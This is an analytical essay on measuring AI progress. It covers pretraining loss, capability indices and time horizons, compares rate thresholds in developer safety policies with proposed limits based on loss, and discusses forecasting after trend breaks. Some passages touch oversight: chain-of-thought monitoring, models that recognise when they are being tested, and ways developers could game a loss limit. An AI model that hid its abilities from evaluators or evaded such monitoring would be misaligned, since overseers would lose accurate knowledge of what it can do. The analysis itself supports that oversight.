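Loss and ECI score are still related. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight reasoning models overall. About half of the progress therefore happened without any improvement in the loss. At OpenAI, that share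 must have been much higher before 2026, because the loss was almost flat.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. It says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. It also thinks AI could conceivably bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics, which would mean the larger break is still to come.

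In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a more detailed version of the same explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra came another five or six months after Spud, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That gap would have given OpenAI enough time to fix the earlier problems, apply two years of ordinary human research and use its accumulated computing power in a few larger runs. gw considers this the hypothesis that any other explanation has to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

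If gw is right, the break is mainly a delayed jump in level, and the loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog is gone. As a rough check, a straight line from GPT-3.5 in November 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 falls by 0.057 a year. GPT-4 was ahead of this line, GPT-4o was almost exactly on it, and o3 was about ten months behind. This pattern fits a company that stalled and then caught up.

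But a line through the two end points can't show whether the decline will now slow. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November, which METR left out of its fit. That model's loss of 0.732 is already half a year ahead of the line, though part of the lead comes from how models are dated, since a released model usually goes on the chart some months after the company has trained it.

### Could the kink be an artefact?

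Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes from how the company measured it. Ivanov discusses a criticism he links to Ord, that OpenAI tested its models on code, which developers have emphasized more when training recent models. A model could then get better at predicting the test data without getting better at predicting text in general.

Ivanov's own data suggest that this matters little. He measured loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his main estimate hardly changed with the choice of text. However, his models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and that range could produce a strong correlation even if newer models had a modest extra advantage on code. He also had no access to OpenAI's models, whose training data may have changed more abruptly.

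With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result makes it less likely that OpenAI's newer models did well only because they had learned the habits of OpenAI's programmers. It doesn't rule out a general shift towards code, which could have happened at both companies.

The published figures may also mix two tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Zvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If tokens get longer, a text contains fewer of them and each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on the old one. The chart would then understate progress before 2024, and the true slope ratio would be lower than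 7.1. But a switch in 2024 could not cause a kink in 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that companies may need to report the loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

Zvi also reports that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. This matters less for the trend than for any single value, because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect all of them.

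The size of the gains is also uncertain. Some of the code is unpredictable even in principle, so the loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows its minimum. The fall from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have removed 16% of the avoidable loss if the minimum were zero, and 47% if it were 0.6. The kink's date and slope ratio are the same either way. But OpenAI expects that near the minimum, smaller improvements in the loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so a straight line on this chart could hide an acceleration in ability.

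### Anthropic's loss

In December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses. Anthropic measures them on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 in February 2024. The loss then stayed at 0.279 for three consecutive models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model at the time, reached 0.237. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225.

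The loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so these figures help to test whether reinforcement learning alone explains Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. The next table gives the average yearly fall in the loss for two ways of dividing the record.

| Where the record is divided | Before | After, up to the unreleased November model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 0.018 | 0.031 (1.7 times) |
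| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 0.020 | 0.043 (2.1 times) |

机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as clearly steeper in 2026. Both ratios are consistent with that, but they are probably too high, because dividing the record at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at the end of a flat stretch, lowers the old rate. Both later rates also have the same dating problem as OpenAI's unreleased model. Comparing only Anthropic's unreleased models avoids that problem, and their loss fell even faster, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, but three months is a short period. Better pretraining probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, but there are too few figures to tell how much, and they show nothing like OpenAI's sevenfold change.

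They do show that Anthropic's pretraining methods improved. Claude Opus 5.5 is in a smaller model tier than Mythos Preview, but its loss in September 2026 was 0.243, lower than Mythos Preview's loss five months earlier.

A chart of training compute could stay flat while models improved quickly, because Kaplan says better algorithms have become the main source of progress. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including frontier models, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and often far fewer. The earlier outside guess of about 10²⁷ for Mythos Preview can be right only if that model was an exception.

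### Do capability indices have a real scale?

One ECI point may not represent the same amount of ability at 120 as at 160, because the spacing depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses to turn benchmark scores into abilities. On that curve, a rise from 73% to 88% on a typical benchmark counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 95% to 98%. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

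Changing the spacing of the scale would leave the order of the models and the dates of any breaks nearly the same. A lead measured in years of progress would also hold, as long as the analyst rescaled the old trend along with the data instead of fitting a new straight line. But claims that one model was twice as big an advance as another, or that progress accelerated smoothly, depend entirely on the spacing.

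The time horizon has more natural units, but its growth can be measured in hours or in doublings. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) is larger than all earlier progress combined when measured in hours, but only a little over one doubling. Doublings are the better unit if each one opens up a similar number of useful tasks, so that there are about as many between one and two hours long as between eight and sixteen. If most of the value lies in projects that take months, even a straight line on a logarithmic scale understates the acceleration.

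Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When reasoning models arrived, the ECI trend jumped by 4.7 points and became about 2.2 times as steep. Converted to minutes, the same jump almost doubles the task length, and the trend becomes about 4 times as steep at the break. The break has the same date on both scales, but the change in rate is nearly twice as large in minutes.

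A more serious possibility is that the scale changed over time. People design benchmarks to separate the best current models from one another, so the tests change along with the models. If the tests that arrived in 2024 favoured the step-by-step, checkable reasoning that companies were starting to train, the index could have started rising faster without a general acceleration. The ECI's formula can distinguish better models from easier tests only under the assumption that every benchmark follows the same kind of curve.

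METR's data partly address this objection. Growth in the time horizon also sped up on METR's original set of tasks, so new tasks cannot explain that acceleration. But a fixed set can still favour one kind of work, and Epoch AI's WeirdML index, for instance, showed no acceleration. The 2024 break is therefore better established for the kinds of work in the tests that show it than for AI ability in general.

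### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

Naam takes this objection further, arguing that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer because a computer must be able to score them, whereas real research is messier. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, while Naam's figure for work inside OpenAI is 16 minutes.

The OpenAI figure is generous, because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the models' tools. By his comparison, the forecast in the scenario *AI 2027* was too high by a factor of more than 100.

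Part of the 33-fold gap between OpenAI's figure and the extrapolated horizon comes from how METR times its tasks. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold correction would shrink the gap to about threefold.

Exponential growth also makes constant-factor gaps less important than they look. If task lengths double every three and a half months, models close a 33-fold gap in about a year and a half and a threefold gap in about six months.

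Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, based on OpenAI's slow progress between June and October. Google has published figures for only one period, so those figures cannot show a trend.

A change in the mix of tasks could produce the same result. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of clear two-hour tasks and 50% of vague ones, and a quarter of the tasks researchers give it are vague. Its overall success rate is 80%. A better model succeeds on 95% of the clear tasks and 60% of the vague ones, but because researchers trust it more, half of the tasks they give it are vague. The overall rate falls to 77.5%, although the new model is better at both kinds of task.

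Naam's evidence also barely covers Anthropic, the company for which the case for a recent speed-up is strongest, because Anthropic has not published comparable data. He accepts that Anthropic's scores rose faster but thinks much of this was catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

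Still, the tasks in Naam's data are part of AI research, so they are closer than any benchmark to the work a feedback loop would have to speed up. OpenAI could remove the effect of the changing mix of tasks by giving each new model the same sample of its researchers' past requests.

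## Rate thresholds and level limits in AI developers' safety policies

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its safety policy that applies when AI doubles the company's rate of progress. That month, OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on the level of AI, measured mainly by pretraining loss, that no company would pass until it could monitor its models better. The two rules apply to different discontinuities, because a company can double its rate of progress while far below a level limit, or jump past the limit without meeting a rate threshold.

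### How the policies define acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains a threshold for automated research. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

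The acceleration test applies if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D" and the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress if it continued.

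Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective compute by 9. At double the rate, a year would multiply it by 81. The policy doesn't specify which metric to use, a minimum period for the doubling, or a date by which an expected doubling has to arrive.

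The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. This threshold is based on the model's usefulness and doesn't require progress to speed up by any particular amount. The higher one, Critical, requires either an AI research scientist better than any human or a measured acceleration. To meet the acceleration condition, OpenAI would have to make a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

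The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one threshold at the point where developers' use of a model has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates." A separate threshold covers models that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

| Acceleration test | Baseline | Multiple | How long it must last | Does expected acceleration count? |
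|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Expected rate without significant AI help, and fastest past rate without it | 2 | No minimum | Yes |
| OpenAI (Critical), April 2025 | 2024 | 5 | Several months | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" | No minimum | No |

A company would meet OpenAI's test much later than Anthropic's. If it kept up five times its 2024 pace for only three months, it would make as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 rate. Google DeepMind's test has no number, so whether the company has met it is entirely a matter of judgement.

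### The moving baseline

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold twice since February 2026, when the test was compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers noticed that "progress" could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. As Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of changes, the April version clarified that it meant capabilities. The two readings set very different thresholds, because the company estimated that month that doubling its rate of progress would take a roughly 40-fold gain in productivity.

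The July version addressed the case in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed from 14 points a year to 7, perhaps because good ideas were running out, and AI keeps it at 14. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not meet the threshold, since the slowdown might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. The company wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, but admits that this has been hard to turn into a test.

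The choice makes sense for detecting a change in the rate, but it can hide a strong feedback loop. If the other causes of the slowdown went away, for example because many new chips arrived, the rate would jump with no change in how much AI was helping.

The historical baseline matters just as much. In Epoch AI's fit for the whole industry, the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. A threshold of twice the earlier rate, 16.6 points a year, would have been easy to reach in 2025, before AI was doing much of the research. A threshold of twice the later rate would be 31 points a year. A company improving by 20 points a year would clearly exceed the first threshold but fall well short of the second.

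Using the fastest past rate prevents a false alarm of this kind. It also gives the company a reason to attribute any fast period to people, because progress that people made without much help from AI can raise the baseline. For example, METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. If that pace had lasted for three generations of models and Anthropic had attributed it to people, the company would have needed to double that pace to meet the threshold.

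### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic applies the threshold in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. METR had already criticised the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mostly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI would speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

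Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models the company had in mid-July, did address acceleration. Its public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also stated that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

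METR read both versions and calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed what it calls the early-warning threshold.

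METR was right about the wording. Anthropic's private estimate was a wide range centred near the threshold, but the public version presented it as a finding that the company was below the threshold. A gap of 0.03 is far too small to support that finding. If the old rate is 14 points a year, progress at 1.97 times that rate differs from progress at twice that rate by 0.4 points a year. The uncertainty in a single model's score is often about 2.5 points in either direction, so the two paths would take around six years to move that far apart. Averaging many models would shorten the wait, but not enough to make the distinction useful.

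Anthropic and METR also made different comparisons. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its speed with what it would have been without AI. METR's later estimate of 1.9 is relative to Anthropic's own past speed. The policy requires a doubling on both comparisons. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, as METR guessed, Anthropic in October was moving about 1.6 times as fast as it would have without the extra AI help, and somewhat more than 1.6 times as fast as it would have with no AI at all. METR's central figures are therefore below 2 relative to Anthropic's past speed and probably also relative to its speed without AI, but both are uncertain enough that the true values could be higher.

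Observation alone therefore did not settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold, but the policy also counts expectations. METR had found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year. After reading her colleagues' findings and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

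So both of Anthropic's documents can be correct, because the August report covers what AI had done by July and the November filing covers what Anthropic expected next. But outsiders can check the November claim even less than the August one. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model during its assessment, but the report it published is heavily redacted.

### What happens when a company meets the threshold

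Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training models. Under its policy before February 2026, Anthropic would have had to stop at certain thresholds unless it could be sure that its AI was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge, partly because executives saw little sense in stopping while competitors went ahead.

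Anthropic now commits to pursuing a published list of safety goals, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. These include ambitious research on protecting its models from theft, and a system that records all critical AI development work so that AI can check it for suspicious behaviour. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version and comment publicly. Anthropic promises to delay development only in narrower cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

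In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point by which Anthropic plans to have these protections ready. The company would therefore need to anticipate the doubling, but rates are slow to measure.

### Why a rate threshold is confirmed late

Suppose a company's rate suddenly becomes r times the old one, and an analyst compares the past twelve months with a normal year. Until a full year has passed, some of those twelve months still belong to the slower period. The measured ratio m months after the jump is

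1 + (r − 1) · m/12

so it reaches 2 only after 12/(r − 1) months. If the rate doubles, that takes a full year. If it triples, it takes six months, and if it becomes five times as fast, three months. An analyst who knew the date of the jump could fit a new line from that date and get an answer sooner, but would first have to find the date and would then have only a few models to fit.

The estimates for Anthropic rose as this predicts, from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then to METR's 1.9. Part of the increase may be real, because AI was probably helping more each month, but a constant doubling would also have produced rising estimates as the data came in.

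Publication adds further delay. METR's verdict on the July models appeared on 5 November, about sixteen weeks after the date the August report covered. When progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, sixteen weeks of it equals about seven months at the old rate. By the time the verdict appeared, Anthropic had finished training two newer models, which The Indian Express calls Model 3 and Model 4.

Counting expected acceleration is a sensible response to these delays, since a company that waited for proof would respond a year after a doubling. But the decision then rests on a forecast made by the company that has to bear the consequences. An outside group with full access could check that forecast, but under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and one other officer make the final judgement on the company's risk reports.

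### Limits based on pretraining loss

A level limit avoids the need to measure a slope. In the post that published OpenAI's losses, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it, with further limits to follow. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, similarly proposed successive limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each one.

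Pachocki argues for a limit on loss because important abilities have emerged at particular losses without anyone knowing in advance which ones would appear. He expects more to emerge at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, along with models that are better at recognising when people are testing them. A loss limit would make developers pause before that range, even though nobody knows which dangers to test for. Pachocki also thinks the usual concern with fully automated research misses the earlier danger that AI could transform pretraining alone while people still run everything else. A loss limit would apply whether people or AI made the progress, so nobody would have to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI, as Anthropic's threshold would require.

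There may be little time to agree on a first limit. OpenAI's unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the pace METR estimated for 2026, or in about seven months at its average pace since 2022.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in December that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The first objection is hard to dispute. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's AECI, which also covers other developers' models. The arrival of reasoning models would therefore not have counted towards a loss limit. Pachocki concedes that written-out reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its loss.

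In Ivanov's data on open-weight models, about half of the progress happened at a fixed loss. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit that stopped all improvement in loss would only roughly halve their progress. It would probably slow them by less than that, because they could use the freed computing power for reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears.

Companies could also game the number because it depends on the test text. OpenAI and Anthropic use different texts, so a shared limit requires a shared test. If companies could see that text, a company trying to stay under the limit could leave out training data that resembles it, which would make its model look weaker than it is. Training on the text would have the opposite effect, because it would lower the measured loss.

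Kaplan published Anthropic's losses and offered to collaborate. His objections support adding a second measure more than abandoning limits, and Pachocki's wording allows for one. Developers could stop when a model reached either a given loss or a given score on an index such as the ECI, whichever came first. The index would register gains from reinforcement learning, but people would have to keep adding harder benchmarks, and each change to the tests would give people a reason to dispute whether the limit had moved.

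Anthropic once used a level measure to decide when to test its models. Its October 2024 policy called for a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements after pretraining. The second condition addressed the same gap that Kaplan sees in a loss limit.

### How each rule responds to a jump

Suppose an index of AI capability normally rises by 10 points a year. A company reaches the rate threshold when the index has gained at least 20 points in the past twelve months, and it reaches the level limit when the index hits a fixed score. The table shows when a company would reach each one.

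| What happens | Points below the limit beforehand | Reaches the level limit | Meets the rate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 5 | After 6 months | Never |
| Leap of 8 points | 5 | At once | Never |
| Leap of 15 points | 60 | After 4.5 years | At once, but only for a year |
| Rate doubles | 60 | After 3 years | After 1 year |
| Rate doubles | 5 | After 3 months | After 1 year |

The leap of 8 points crosses the limit immediately, but a year of normal growth brings the total gain to only 18 points. Claude Mythos Preview was a leap of this kind. Its lead of 5.1 months would by itself have made the year's progress about 1.4 times the usual amount, well short of a doubling. A larger leap meets the rate threshold for a while, and then the measured rate falls back to normal. Requiring the faster pace to continue, as OpenAI does, would screen out most such false alarms. Anthropic's policy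 instead depends on whether AI caused the change and whether the trend is likely to speed up further.

If the rate of progress doubles far below the level limit, a developer meets the rate threshold two years before it reaches the limit. This early warning is the main advantage of a rate threshold, but slow progress can also meet the threshold if the old rate was unusually low. Between GPT-4 and o3, OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.004 a year, so a threshold of twice that rate would have applied at 0.008 a year, which is still almost no progress. Anthropic guards against this by using the fastest past rate as its baseline. A single-year baseline, such as OpenAI's 2024, does so only if that year was normal.

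The first row shows the opposite weakness. A company that improves at a steady pace never reaches a rate threshold, however capable its models become. Only a limit on the level directly serves the aim of keeping AI from passing human ability before people can control it.

The rate still matters to a company that accepts a level limit, because it determines how early the company has to prepare. If the required safeguards take six months to build and the index rises by 10 points a year, the company should start when the index is 5 points below the limit. If the rate doubles, the company should start at 10 points below. If it still waited until 5 points below, it would reach the limit after three months, with half of the work left.

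## What each kind of jump does to a forecast

If a forecaster misses a jump in level, the forecast is too low by the same number of points in every later year, but if they miss a jump in rate, the shortfall grows each year. Mistaking a jump in level for a jump in rate also causes a growing error, this time by making the forecast too high. Getting the rate right after a jump therefore matters more than getting the level right, although the rate takes longer to measure.

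### How the errors grow

In the earlier example, an index of AI capability had been rising by 10 points a year. In world A it jumps by 10 points and then returns to its old pace, and in world B the pace doubles. Suppose AI can do a research engineer's job once the index is 60 points higher than it was just before the break. Reaching that level would take six years on the old trend, five years in world A, and three years in world B.

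| Threshold, in points above the break | Old trend | World A (leap) | World B (doubled rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | at once | 6 months |
| 20 | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 60 | 6 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 120 | 12 years | 11 years | 6 years |

The leap brings each of these dates forward by one year. The doubled rate halves the time left until each threshold, so the nearest arrives six months sooner and the furthest six years sooner.

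A forecast that extends the old trend will be too low by J + d·h points h years after the break. After one year, the error is 10 points in both worlds. After five years, it is still 10 in world A but has grown to 50 in world B. A forecaster who assumes world B when world A is real will predict a gain of 100 points by year five, which is 40 too many.

A forecaster who misses a jump in level will underestimate METR's time horizon by the same factor at every later date, which is a constant gap on a logarithmic scale. Missing a jump in rate makes that factor grow. If horizons double every three and a half months and the forecaster assumes seven, the forecast is too low by a factor of 3.3 after one year, 11 after two and 35 after three.

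### Updating on a second reading

At the end of the first year, the true gain is 20 points in both worlds, so a measurement then leaves the odds between them unchanged. A year later, it is 30 points in world A and 40 in world B. I assume that measured scores are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 4 points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 4 points of it.

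Now the index reads 38. That is 2 points from world B's prediction and 8 points from world A's. With normal scatter, the probability of a reading is proportional to e^(−x²/(2 · 4²)), where x is its distance from the prediction, so the reading favours world B by

e^((8² − 2²)/32) = e^1.875 ≈ 6.5 to 1

Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by this number. Someone who had thought a level jump was three times as likely as a rate jump should now think a rate jump is about twice as likely as a level jump.

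After one more year, the predictions would be 40 and 60, five standard deviations apart, and a reading of 57 would favour world B by thousands to one.

The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the size of each possible jump, which is rarely true. The index was 10 points above the old trend after one year and 18 after two. If the forecaster has to estimate the sizes from these same two readings, the best-fitting level jump is 14 points and the best-fitting rate jump is 9.2 points a year. The rate jump still fits better, but the readings are only about 2.7 times as likely under it, so odds of 3 to 1 for a level jump would fall to roughly even. With real data, a second reading therefore often leaves both possibilities open.

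While both worlds remain possible, stating each outcome with its probability is more useful than giving a single number. At 2 to 1 in favour of world B, the average forecast for year five is about 87 points, but the index will be near 100 in world B and near 60 in the other.

### Simpler rules

Many forecasters use a rule of thumb instead. When AI Impacts measured historical trends, it adopted a new, faster trend at the third point, after two discontinuities in a row. Ryan Greenblatt followed a similar rule in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations, which he considered a small update by itself because some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. Partly for this reason, he went from expecting progress in 2026 to be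 a bit slower than in 2025 to expecting it to be considerably faster. He also raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

Such a rule works only if forecasters measure the second surprise from the latest score, not from the old trend. In world A, the index is 10 points above the old trend after one year and again after two, so a single leap produces two high readings in a row. AI Impacts' calculation avoids this mistake because it starts from the last data point.

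The rule also ignores the size of the surprise. A reading of 33 in year two would be a second gain above the old pace, but it would favour the level jump by about 3.5 to 1, because it is closer to 30 than to 40.

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied the same problem in forecasts of national economies and argued that unexpected shifts in the average or trend of a series cause most large forecasting failures. One remedy they examined is intercept correction, which adds the latest error to the next forecasts. In the simplest case, the forecaster starts from the latest score and keeps the old slope. A more drastic method assumes that the next gain will equal the last one. The table shows how these methods perform when someone in year two forecasts the index for year five.

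| Method | Shortfall in world A | Shortfall in world B | Standard deviation from scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the old trend | 10 points | 50 points | 0 |
| Start from the latest score, keep the old rate | 0 | 30 points | 4 points |
| Start from the latest score, repeat last year's gain | 0 | 0 | 20 points |

Intercept correction fully corrects a forecast that missed a leap, but only partly corrects one that missed a change of rate. Repeating the last gain corrects both on average, but it magnifies any noise in the last two scores, so a forecast three years ahead can easily be 20 points off. It can also go badly wrong right after a leap. In year one of world A, it would project the leap forward as if it were a normal year's progress and predict 100 points for year five, when the true figure is 60.

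A forecaster who looks only a few months ahead can therefore use intercept correction without worrying much about the kind of break. For forecasts several years ahead, every mechanical method has either a large possible bias or a large random error, so evidence about the cause of the break helps.

### The record since 2025

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

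Todd's own forecasts show how a forecaster can miss a change of rate. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old pace and the new. Progress then stayed on the faster trend. He also underestimated the chance of further acceleration.

This hedge was reasonable, but it explains only a small part of his largest errors. In Epoch AI's fit, the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it. A forecast made in March 2025 using a rate halfway between these would be about 6 points too low by the end of 2026, which is five months of progress at the faster rate. But on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Todd's forecast was more than three years too late. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40%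 by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Another cause was that Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step on a logarithmic trend as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects another 2 points every six months would predict 10%, which is far too low even though the trend never broke.

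Progress on FrontierMath was also faster than a general doubling would suggest. The odds of a right answer (the share right divided by the share wrong) are a convenient measure for a test with a maximum score. Todd's two predictions imply that these odds would grow about 70-fold in four years. They grew more than 20-fold in roughly nine months, which is about four times as fast on a logarithmic scale. So either AI progress sped up more in mathematics than in general, or the odds exaggerate progress near the top of this benchmark.

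Forecasters also misjudged how one ability relates to another. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. He could not have corrected that belief by estimating how fast benchmark scores were rising.

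Greenblatt made a comparable error about software. He had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long as METR's when the results were easy and cheap to check. By early 2026 he put the factor at about 20, and thought it could be well over 100. If task length doubles every three and a half months, the difference between 4 and 20 is about eight months of progress. This is an error in level, although it could look like an acceleration to someone who switched from one kind of task to the other.

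Some forecasts were about right. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this time. He also predicted that AI would complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, which seemed on track. Short-range benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath and got 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and got 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low.

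Better results at short range are weak evidence that forecasters missed a change of rate. A missed change would produce this pattern because its effect builds up over time, but almost any source of error does more damage at longer range. It is also odd that one group correctly predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his own panel, predicted 32% for a year later. Who made the forecast and how they understood the benchmark may have mattered as much as the break.

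### Two forecasts for 2026

Level and rate are easier to separate in Ajeya Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon. In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would bring this to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40. The faster trend since 2024, a doubling every 109 days on METR's original tasks, would have given about 50 hours. Her median was much closer to the long-run trend than to the faster one.

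A month later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra didn't take the number literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. She now guessed the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

In this revision she corrected the starting level and also accepted a higher rate, and the higher rate accounts for most of the change. From 12 hours in February, the long-run trend reaches about 35 hours in December. The faster trend reaches between 80 and 125 hours, depending on which set of METR's tasks one uses.

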